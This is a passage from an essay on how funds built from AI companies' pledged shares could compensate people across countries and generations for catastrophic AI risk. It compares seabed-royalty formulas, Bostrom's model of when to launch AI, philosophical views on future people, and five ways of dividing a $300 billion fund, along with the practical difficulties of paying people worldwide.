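India, with 20.51% of the people and an income of $1,916 per person, would receive 7.23% of the money. Somalia, with 0.22% of the people and an income of $107 per person, would receive 3.19%. India has 93 times as many people as Somalia but would get about 2.3 times as much money. If $1 billion were distributed, each Indian would get about five cents and each Somali about two dollars.

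The gap arises partly because Somalis are much poorer than Indians and partly because the square root reduces the amount per person in populous countries. Tuvalu has roughly 11,000 people and nearly three times India's income per head, yet it would get more than $10 per person out of the same $1 billion. If India split into two equal countries, the same people would receive over a third more money. The Authority found that the square-root formula produced the least inequality and the greatest gain in global welfare. But its comparison treats states as the recipients, so a formula that does well by that measure can still be very unfair to individuals.

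The original formula has no square root, so the amount per person depends only on income. Under it, India would receive 27.72% of the money and Somalia 5.41%. Each Somali would get about 18 times as much as each Indian, in line with the difference in their incomes.

Compensation would pay people equally for bearing the same AI risk, which neither formula would do. If the Norwegian and the farmer had the average incomes of their countries, the square-root formula would give each Malawian about four and a half times as much as each Norwegian, and the original formula would give 80 times as much. Because both formulas use national averages, they would treat a rich landlord in Lilongwe like the farmer, and a homeless man in Oslo like the wealthy Norwegian.

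The Authority would deal with compensation separately. Before sharing the royalties, it would deduct its running costs and put money into an Economic Assistance Fund for developing countries whose exports suffer because of seabed mining. Gabon, for example, exports manganese and could qualify if supplies from the seabed drove down the price. Australia also exports manganese, but it would get nothing for the same loss because it is rich. So the fund bases compensation partly on need. An AI fund could instead start by paying everyone for the risk they bear, including those in rich countries, and then share any surplus by need.

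In 2026 Cooper, a consultant to the Authority, proposed a less direct way to share the royalties. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund* recommends calculating a maximum sum for each country from its population, income and vulnerability to shocks. A government would have to submit an acceptable proposal to receive the money, and a grant of up to $15,000 would help it prepare one. Another part of the fund would pay for training and research centres. The scheme might produce better projects than plain transfers to governments, but it would be even less like compensation.

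The Authority has not yet adopted any of these rules. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July whether to distribute the money directly or indirectly. It agreed to use draft regulations from 2024 as the basis for further work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina want the Authority to keep considering alternatives to the proposed fund.

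There is also no money to share yet. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that member states are still negotiating the mining rules and that 46 countries support a moratorium or pause. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against such mining, notes that the Authority has not approved any commercial mining contracts. Research published by Greenpeace concludes that the current proposals would give developing countries only "meagre, token payments". The Authority itself expects that many countries would receive very little in the early years, while mining is still on a small scale.

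## Allocation between generations

A country that waits decades for its seabed royalties will probably still exist when the money arrives, but many of its present citizens will have died. A fund for AI risk has the same problem, so its designers would have to choose between the old and the young, and between living people and people not yet born.

### The exposed by date of birth

Suppose that AI remains dangerous until 2050, and that by then people have either brought it safely under control or suffered a catastrophe.

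An AI catastrophe could take perhaps nine years of life from an 80-year-old woman. She could gain a great deal if AI soon produced treatments for ageing, and very little otherwise. Bostrom and colleagues propose paying people only after AI has turned out well, which would make her hard to pay because she will almost certainly be dead by 2050. Even if the payment came early enough to give her a one in four chance of collecting it, it would have to be four times as large as a certain payment to be worth as much to her beforehand, so it would be simpler to pay her now.

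A 20-year-old would lose about 60 years of life if an AI catastrophe killed her. Otherwise, she will probably still be alive in 2050, and could enjoy any benefits that arrive that late for several decades.

A boy born in 2035 would spend his first fifteen years in danger and could lose almost his entire life. Nobody can pay him today, but a fund could open an account for him at birth. A fund that drew up its list of recipients in 2026 would leave him out, although he would face the same danger as an older sister who was on the list.

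People born after 2050 never face the danger, but they live with its results. They gain enormously and lose nothing if AI has gone well. If it has gone badly without killing everyone, they may be born into a poor and polluted world, or one in which AI systems hold power permanently. A compensation fund could pay them only if it survived the disaster. If humanity went extinct, they would never be born, so the fund could not compensate them.

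### Paying by the life or by the year

At the American price of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, someone with 40 years left to live receives $2,500 per remaining year. A fund that paid everyone at that yearly rate would give the 20-year-old, with 60 years left, $150,000 and the 80-year-old, with nine years left, $22,500, while a fund that paid the same amount per person would give them $100,000 each.

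Compensating people by the year of life lost may undervalue the time old people have left, although it seems a natural measure of what an early death takes away. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their time.

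Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so an 80-year-old has little left to lose. He rejects this view because it probably confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If AI restored her health, her ninetieth year might be as good as her thirtieth.

Bostrom also doesn't think the young deserve priority simply because they have lived less. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it. This is compatible with compensating the young more for AI risk, because both people in his example stand to gain the same number of years, while a 20-year-old stands to lose far more years to an AI catastrophe than an 80-year-old does.

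### Bostrom's model of when to take the risk

Age also affects whether developing AI is a good gamble for a person. Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In his paper, he considers only what would be best for people who already exist, not those who might be born later.

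In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If AI succeeds, everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. This gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so that x < 97%.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

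Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk is worth more than the danger of dying of something else in the meantime. Let p be the risk if AI is launched today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m the yearly death rate before AI, and n the yearly death rate after it succeeds. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)],

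or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the average person should wait about eight months.

Putting different ages into these formulas gives very different answers:

| | Aged 20 | World average | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without AI | 60 | 40 | 9 |
| Highest risk that still raises life expectancy, if success brings 1,400 years | 95.7% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
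| The same, if success adds only 20 years | 25% | 33% | 69% |
| Best delay if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year | 4 years | 8 months | None |
| Best delay if it starts at 50% | 12.7 years | 9.4 years | None |

The delays are calculated as if a person's chance of dying were the same every year. That chance is actually very low at 20 and rises with age, so the 20-year-old could accept an even longer delay.

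The same project can give one person a claim to compensation and another none. Suppose it carries a 50% risk of killing everyone immediately and adds 20 years to each person's life if it succeeds. An 80-year-old who would otherwise live nine more years can then expect 14.5, so she gains even if nobody pays her. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live 60 more years can expect only 40.

Bostrom tests several changes to the model. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the average person's eight months become 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately. If safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

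Bostrom also argues that the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. He says people in rich countries live so much longer that they have more years left on average, so the younger populations of poor countries do not generally give them a reason to prefer a later launch. The comparison between Malawi and Norway may well be an exception, because Malawi's population is so young.

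### Replies to Bostrom

The model assumes that the benefits reach everyone. Bostrom says his paper does not cover how they are divided, including between the leading country's citizens and everyone else. For the farmer in Malawi, that division is the most important question. If the new treatments never reach her, she has the same number of years left with AI as without it, so she should accept no risk from it.

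Averages can also hide who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under his simplest model, a launch that was certain to kill 90% of people would then count as worthwhile, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would say that the survivors' long lives compensated the dead. Bostrom doesn't endorse such a launch, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

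In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people want. He suspects ordinary people would think you were mad if you offered them a thousand-year life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

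A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another replied that people seem to care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, judging by how they save and how few children they have. Bostrom told critics that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated view, and that he does not think they are all that matters.

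The people making the decisions may also have reason to accept more risk than is good for humanity. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. For example, a 60-year-old executive who wants to live to see a cure for ageing has a reason to hurry that his grandchildren do not share.

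However, delay has drawbacks and may shift danger from later people to present ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of building more capable systems, which a pause stops, from the danger of existing systems, which continues during a pause. An extra month of safety research is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more danger from later development than people face during that month. Someone who dies in an accident during the pause has borne a risk partly for the benefit of later generations.

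### A person born in 2070

Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan has a granddaughter, born in 2070. A war fought with AI weapons in the 2040s has left the country poor and its air polluted. The granddaughter has a chronic lung disease, but she is glad to be alive.

If the companies had developed AI more slowly, there would have been no war. But the girl would also have taken a different job, met a different man, or had her children in a different month. Any of these changes would have brought together a different egg and sperm, so the granddaughter would never have existed. Somebody else, probably with healthier lungs, would have been born instead.

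It is hard to say what AI companies take from a future person whose existence depends on their decisions. Compensation usually puts a person in the position she would otherwise have been in, but this person would otherwise not exist. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit and others made well known in the early 1980s. Parfit (1982) argues in *Future Generations* that risky long-term policies do not harm the people who are born because of them, provided their lives are worth living.

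The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes three intuitions that cannot all be true. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes someone worse off. The second is that giving someone a flawed life that is still worth living does not make her worse off if she could not have existed otherwise. The third is that a choice like the companies' is wrong.

The problem arises only when a decision precedes a person's conception and helps determine who is born. The boy born in 2035 does not owe his existence to a system that a company trains in 2040, so he can object to it just as an adult can. The granddaughter could likewise complain if a company carelessly released a pathogen in 2080 and made her ill.

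A philosopher could reply to Parfit by redefining harm. On a threshold view, an act harms someone if it leaves her below a certain standard, whether or not she would have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* considers standards based on equality, on priority for the worse off, and on having enough. If the standard is having enough, and enough includes clean air and basic medicine, the companies harmed the granddaughter and owe her what she needs to reach that standard.

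The threshold is hard to set. A low one would let the companies turn a rich world into a barely adequate one and owe nothing, but under a high one, parents in poor countries would count as harming their children merely by having them.

Other philosophers think that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. Suppose a thief steals a woman's plane ticket and the plane crashes. The theft saved her life, but the thief still owes her the price of the ticket. Hurley and Weinberg argue that people in the granddaughter's position can have claims of their own, which others violate even if those people end up no worse off. Parfit answers that such people are glad to exist, so they would consent to what was done and thereby waive their claims. Hurley and Weinberg reply that he misrepresents the role of consent. They seem right that gladness is not enough, because the woman may be glad of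 the theft without ever having permitted it.

This reply is the granddaughter's best argument for payment. Using it to work out an amount is harder, because her claim to clean air has no set price. The cost of treating her lungs would be a reasonable minimum.

A third possibility is to drop the idea that a wrong must be bad for somebody. A world of people with healthy lungs is better than a world of people with diseased ones, even if the two worlds contain different people. Such impersonal reasons easily explain why the companies should have been more careful. But if the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

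Impersonal reasons have a more practical drawback for a compensation fund. They give a company reason to prevent the war, but they don't show that it owes the granddaughter anything once she is born. They therefore support spending on safety much better than they support paying compensation to people alive in 2070.

### Poorer ancestors and richer descendants

If AI goes well, the great-granddaughter of a poor farmer in Malawi will probably be far richer than anyone in the farmer's village today. Even without AI, a century of 2% annual growth would make income per person about seven times as high, and with AI it could grow much faster. A fund that held back $1,000 from the farmer for her great-granddaughter would deprive the farmer of a year's income to benefit someone who might hardly notice the money.

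Allocating the benefits of AI by need favours people who are poor now. Allocating them by exposure to catastrophic risk gives a boy born in 2035 as strong a claim as a poor farmer today, even if the boy later becomes rich.

Both principles support giving to people born into a damaged world, because they would be poor and their poverty would result from the risk. But a fund that held AI companies' shares would probably have the least to give them.

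John Rawls, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the first systematic account of obligations to future people, faced a similar problem. He thought inequalities should benefit the worst off, but the worst off are often the earliest generation, and later generations cannot send money back to them. Yet if the earliest generation saved nothing, no society would ever escape poverty. Under his just savings principle, each generation should save what it would want earlier generations to have saved for it. These savings are meant to build and preserve just institutions, such as working courts and schools, rather than to make descendants as rich as possible. Once those institutions are secure, a generation may stop adding to its savings, but it must still pass on what it inherited.

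Applied to AI, this principle would not require the farmer to sacrifice anything to make her great-granddaughter even richer. But gambling with the institutions themselves would be wrong under the principle, and an AI company could not justify it by promising that later generations would be wealthy. The principle is a rule of distributive justice, however, so it does not specify whom a company should compensate.

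### Discounting later lives

How much to set aside for later people also depends on whether their welfare counts for less because it comes later. Discounting money makes sense because money can be invested. A fund that earns 3% above inflation needs only about $1,000 today to pay someone $19,000 in a century. It is also reasonable to count an extra dollar for less if its recipient will be rich or may never be born.

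The dispute is over pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, a death in a hundred years would count for about a nineteenth as much as a death today. A fund facing a $19,000 claim due in a hundred years would treat it as a claim for $1,000 and set aside about $52, which would grow to $1,000 at 3% interest. The claimant would receive $1,000 instead of $19,000 only because she was born later.

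People can reasonably apply pure time preference to their own lives, for example by choosing to enjoy their money at 30 and be poorer at 70. Bostrom uses it this way in his models. But it is much harder to justify when one person decides and another bears the consequences. A company that buried toxic waste could hardly defend itself by saying that the people it would poison had not been born yet.

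Supporters of discounting reasonably argue that if every future person counts equally, the present generation would have to give up nearly everything, and so would the next. Since humanity may last for a million years, a gain of a few dollars for each later generation could justify a policy that costs the present one a fortune. But discounting is a crude way to avoid such sacrifices. One could instead limit what any generation has to sacrifice, as Rawls does, and still say that a death in 2126 is as bad as one today.

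The discount rate may matter less for compensation than it seems, because most people with good claims are alive now or will be born soon.

### Permanent funds

Norway and Alaska keep public money in permanent funds, which invest their capital and follow rules that limit spending so that the capital lasts. This is a fair way to share the proceeds of a resource such as oil, because a country can sell its oil only once and later citizens have as good a claim to it as those alive when the drilling started.

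Catastrophic AI risk falls mainly on people who live through the dangerous period. Suppose Anthropic's $74 billion Public Benefit Fund paid equal shares to all 8.3 billion people alive. If it paid out everything at once, each person would get almost $9. If it spent only 3% a year, each would get about 27 cents a year. An 80-year-old would then collect about $2.40 before dying, and a 20-year-old about $16. At that rate, most of the money would eventually go to people born after the danger had passed.

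A fund could compensate the people who bear the risk by spending its capital over the years in which AI is dangerous, and paying people who are old or ill first. It would have to reserve some money for children born during that time. Nobody knows when the danger will end, so the trustees could easily spend too fast and leave nothing for a child born in 2035, or spend too slowly and let old people die before they are paid. A permanent fund makes more sense if the danger never quite goes away, since every generation would then bear some of it.

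### Accounts for children

Savings accounts for children reach the living people who have the most years to lose. The United States already has such accounts, called Trump Accounts, and Musk and SpaceX plan to use them for at least part of their gift. The money can also grow for many years. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 invested at birth would be worth about $2,400 at 18.

Any scheme for children must set a cut-off by date of birth. If a fund opened accounts only for children born from 2027 to 2030, a girl born on 31 December 2026 would get nothing and a boy born the next day would get the full amount. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act has similar cut-offs, but a person's dates of residence have some connection with how much fallout reached her. A birth-year limit has no such connection with AI risk, since both children face the same danger from the day the boy is born. The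 limit would also exclude every adult, including 80-year-olds, who have the least time to wait for another scheme.

A fund meant to compensate people for risk would have to open an account for every child born until the danger passed, and pay adults directly. The limit could be reasonable for a savings policy, either to control cost or because a start in life does more good at 18 than at 60.

If children could not spend the money until adulthood, each account would also have to be somewhat larger, because some children might die before then.

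### Spending on safety now

Safety work could help every generation, but it does least for 80-year-olds, who may die before any catastrophe, and more for 20-year-olds. It could do most for people born later, because it might spare them a damaged world altogether, which payments cannot do for people who don't exist yet.

Faster safety research could reduce the conflict between old and young over timing. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the average person should wait 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 19%. If research halves the risk each year instead, the launch is both earlier and safer, with a wait of 3.9 years and a remaining risk of about 3%. Even an 80-year-old, who would otherwise want to launch immediately, should then wait almost two years.

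These figures estimate the value of faster research, but not its cost. Doubling the budget might double the speed, or it might mostly raise the salaries of the same few researchers. If the extra money did little to improve safety, the 80-year-old would have given up a payment she could have spent this year for a benefit she would probably never see.

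## One fund divided under five rules

When a fund spends its money on safety, an 80-year-old gives up whatever she would otherwise have received, which could be nothing or several hundred dollars, depending on the allocation rule.

### The $300 billion

*La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (October 2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, puts the main AI pledges at almost $300 billion. It counts about $100 billion for Anthropic's fund, more than $180 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake and about $11 billion for Musk's shares, but apparently leaves out the pledges by Anthropic's founders.

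All three figures are out of date. The first was based on an assumed value of $2 trillion for Anthropic, and by late November its fund held about $74 billion. Musk's gift, with SpaceX's matching share, had grown to about $18 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to value. At the end of 2025 its OpenAI holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that investors valued all of OpenAI at that price in November 2026. A quarter of that would be about $310 billion, although sales of new shares may have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

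The same three pledges could therefore be worth from about $260 billion to $400 billion. Adding the pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees would raise the higher figure to about $590 billion. So $300 billion is still a reasonable, if cautious, round number. If the fund were twice as large, every payment below would double.

Most of the money is in unsold shares. Canelakes calculates that Anthropic's fund and its employees' gifts, including the company's matches, lost $12 billion in value between a Thursday and the following Monday. Anthropic's stock market listing raised a record $81.3 billion, so selling $300 billion of shares would take nearly four sales of that size and would probably push prices down.

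Nobody has promised to divide the money in any of the ways below. The companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Musk has promised his part to American children. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds more than half of the total, is a charity and could hardly give money to rich people. The foundation gave out $855 million between March and October 2026, according to La Nación, or about ten cents for each person alive.

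### Five ways to divide it

About 340 million people live in the United States and 8.3 billion in the world. About 800 million live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day after adjusting for local prices.

If the fund paid only residents of the United States, each would receive $882 ($300 billion ÷ 340 million). This would satisfy someone who thinks a country owes more to its own members, or that American taxpayers deserve a return on the research they supported. But it breaks the principle of equal payment for equal risk, because someone in Japan is as exposed to extinction as someone in Ohio but would get nothing.

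Dividing the $300 billion fund equally among the 8.3 billion people alive gives each about $36. Of the five rules, only this one pays all living people the same for the same risk without holding money back. It ignores need, and it leaves out a boy born in 2035, who will also live through the danger. It also pays the shareholder in San Francisco in full, although he chose to invest in AI. Excluding people like him would barely help anyone else. Even if the fund left out every American, everyone else would get less than $38.

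If the $300 billion went only to the 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive $375. The farmer in Malawi would probably qualify. If her $1,000 a year supports a family of five, each person lives on about 55 cents a day, which is well below the extreme poverty line even after adjusting for Malawi's lower prices. The family would receive $1,875, almost two years' income. This rule does the most for people in need, but it does not compensate people for risk. The Japanese pensioner would get nothing, even if poor by Japanese standards.

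The fund could also weight each country's share by population and income, as the Seabed Authority's original formula does. In the Authority's test, each Indian received 1.35 times an equal share, which in this fund would be about $49. Payments per person under the formula are inversely proportional to national income, and the Authority put India's at $1,916 per person. In a country with an average income of G, each person would therefore receive about

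$49 × $1,916 ÷ G.

The average income is roughly $600 in Malawi, $35,000 in Japan and $85,000 in the United States, so the payments are about $156, $3 and $1. These amounts are approximate, partly because the Authority used older incomes and left out the United States, which is not a member. The rule includes everyone alive and favours people in poor countries, but it implies a far lower value for a Japanese life than for a Malawian one.

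Finally, the fund could divide half the money equally among people now alive and reserve the other half for people not yet born. Everyone alive would receive about $18. The share for someone born in 2060 would depend on how long the reserve has to last. If the reserve earned 3% a year above inflation and paid out only that return, it could pay $4.5 billion a year, or about $35 for each of the roughly 130 million babies born annually.

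| Rule | Shareholder in San Francisco | Child in Ohio | Farmer in Malawi | Pensioner in Japan | Someone born in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US residents only | $882 | $882 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone alive, equally | $36 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $0 |
| Extreme poverty only | $0 | $0 | $375 | $0 | $0 |
| Population and income | About $1 | About $1 | About $156 | About $3 | $0 |
| Half held back | $18 | $18 | $18 | $18 | About $35 |

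Holding back half respects the interests of later generations, but it is a poor way to compensate people for risk. If the danger ends in 2050, someone born in 2060 would never face it but would receive almost twice as much as the farmer, who does. A reserve for children born during the danger would make more sense. About 3.1 billion people will be born from 2027 to 2050. Adding the 8.3 billion people now alive makes 11.4 billion, and an equal share would be about $26 each. The fund would need to hold back about 27% of its money instead of half, or less if it earned a good return.

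The choice of rule matters much more to the farmer than to the shareholder. Depending on the rule, she could receive anything from nothing to more than a third of her yearly income. He would receive at most $882, and the value of his AI shares can easily change by more than that in a day.

### The risk these payments could repay

The same sum can be run backwards, to find how much danger a payment would cover. If a fund of F dollars pays N people equally, and V is the price of a life, the payment covers a risk of death of

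r = F ÷ (N × V).

At the American price of $10 million a life, $36 compensates for a risk of death of about 3.6 in a million. Americans run about the same risk of dying on the roads every eleven days.

At the same price, compensating everyone for a 1% risk would cost $830 trillion, nearly 2,800 times the fund. Even a 0.01% risk would cost $8.3 trillion.

A fund covers more risk if the price is lower or the fund is larger. Jones also tests a price of $5 million. Adjusting the American price in proportion to income gives about $1.8 million for the average person in the world and $125,000 for the farmer. Sanders's bill would create a fund worth $7 trillion, or about $843 for each person alive. The table gives the risk that an equal payment to everyone would cover in each case; a 1% risk is 10,000 in a million.

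| Price of a life | $300 billion fund | $7 trillion fund |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.6 in a million | 84 in a million |
| $5 million | 7.2 in a million | 169 in a million |
| $1.8 million | 20 in a million | 469 in a million |
| $125,000 | 289 in a million | 6,747 in a million |

None of these payments is enough to compensate for a 1% risk, let alone the 10% that the median researcher gave in the latest AI Impacts survey. Anyone who accepts either estimate should regard $36 as a token payment, but someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million could fairly call it too generous, even at the American price.

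The farmer might also accept much less money than an American would for the same risk of death. At $125,000 a life, her $375 under the poverty rule would cover a 0.3% risk. At $10 million a life, the shareholder's $882 under the American rule would cover a risk of less than 0.01%. The poverty rule therefore comes closest to paying anyone for a serious risk, even though it is not based on risk, but only if the lower price is fair to the farmer.

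TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill to create the $7 trillion fund virtually no chance of passing Congress. The fund would pay a yearly dividend rather than hand out its capital, and only to Americans. If it did divide all its capital among them, each would get about $20,600, enough to cover a risk of death of about 0.2% if a life is valued at $10 million. In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), Sanders says the public would not lose money even if AI shares crashed. He is right that taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but a crash would still shrink their dividends. The $7 trillion also cannot simply be added to the $300 billion, because both consist largely of shares in the same companies.

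### Finding and paying people

The American rule would be by far the easiest to carry out. Between April and early June 2020, the American tax agency sent about 159 million pandemic relief payments worth about $267 billion, close to the size of this fund. It could do this because it already had most people's addresses or bank details. Even so, more than a million payments went to people who had died, and many of the poorest Americans had to wait because they had not filed a tax return.

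No such list exists for the whole world. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them are children in Africa and South Asia. This problem can be solved. India has given more than a billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints and irises, for little more than a dollar each. Malawi registered about nine million people for identity cards in around six months in 2017.

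Strict identity checks can exclude the people a fund is meant to reach. When the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring fingerprints for food rations, some families who had not linked their identity numbers lost part of their rations. But without checks, people could register several times, which would be tempting where $36 is two weeks' income.

An equal payment at least avoids having to decide who qualifies. Anthropic has suggested paying groups whose jobs AI affects, but The New Indian Express quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, as saying that identifying those people may be the harder challenge. The risk of extinction affects everyone, so a fund that compensated people for that risk would only have to establish that each person existed and had not already been paid. The poverty rule would also require evidence of income. Few poor farmers have payslips,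 so officials often estimate a family's income from its roof, its animals and the number of people in the house. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) tested such methods on survey data from nine African countries and found that they missed many of the poor.

Paying people by mobile phone is far cheaper than sending officials with cash. In 2020 Togo let people register for pandemic relief from a basic phone, and sent the money to the phone accounts of those who qualified. About 1.3 billion adults still have no financial account, but around 900 million of them own a mobile phone. The farmer may well be able to collect $36 at a village shop without visiting a bank.

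Money sent by phone can still be stolen. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, found that its own staff and others had stolen about $900,000 from a programme in eastern Congo. The charity had relaxed its rules there and let staff register phone cards for recipients, some of whom never received the cards. A fund would need to call or visit a sample of recipients to ask whether the money had arrived.

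Conflict and bad government make delivery harder, but not always impossible. During Yemen's civil war, UNICEF paid cash to about 1.4 million families on both sides of the front line. It used a list of welfare recipients from before the war, so it often missed families the war had made poor. Iran's government began paying almost every resident about $45 a month in 2010, so it knows how to reach them, but an American company would need permission under US sanctions to send money there. A fund probably couldn't pay anyone in North Korea without enriching the government. It could set aside almost $1 billion for the country's 26 million people until it found a way to reach them, though some would die before then.

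A more basic problem with very small payments is that delivering them can cost a large part of their value. In 2020 Japan paid every resident 100,000 yen, then about $930. Administration cost about $11 per person, or about 1% of the payment. The same cost would be almost a third of a $36 payment and several times the $3 that a Japanese pensioner would get under the population and income rule.

Suppose delivery costs an average of $5 per person worldwide. Delivering payments to everyone alive would cost about $42 billion, or 14% of the fund. If half the money stayed in reserve, the $5 would be 28% of each $18 payment. Under the population and income rule, the fund would spend about $7 billion to deliver less than $3 billion to people in rich countries. It would do better to leave them out, even though they bear the risk too.

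Handing out shares would avoid having to sell them, but $36 buys less than half of one Anthropic share, and the farmer would need an investment account to hold it. La Nación reports that Gene Sperling, an economist who oversaw the Biden administration's pandemic relief plan, warned that gifts of shares could win public support for a company and weaken attempts to regulate it. If he is right, paying people in shares could leave them in more danger.

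Much of the evidence that cash improves people's lives also comes from larger sums. In a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund, about 1,000 lower-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group received $50 a month. According to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), people who got the larger sum spent much of it on essentials and had more freedom to decide about work and housing. Even the comparison group received more each month than the single payment each person would get if the fund were divided equally worldwide. Brian Galle, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the AI companies could do a great deal of good by concentrating on a specific problem, as the Ford Foundation did when it funded research into better crops in the 1960s. His argument is strong if the companies are donating the money, but weaker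 if they owe it.

A lottery could reduce the cost of making small payments while still giving everyone a claim. The fund could give $1,000 to about one person in 28 instead of $36 to each person. Everyone would have the same expected payment, and the fund would make about 300 million transfers instead of 8.3 billion. Because the harm is itself a chance of death, a chance of money may be a fitting form of compensation. But 27 people in 28, probably including the farmer, would still have borne the risk and received nothing.
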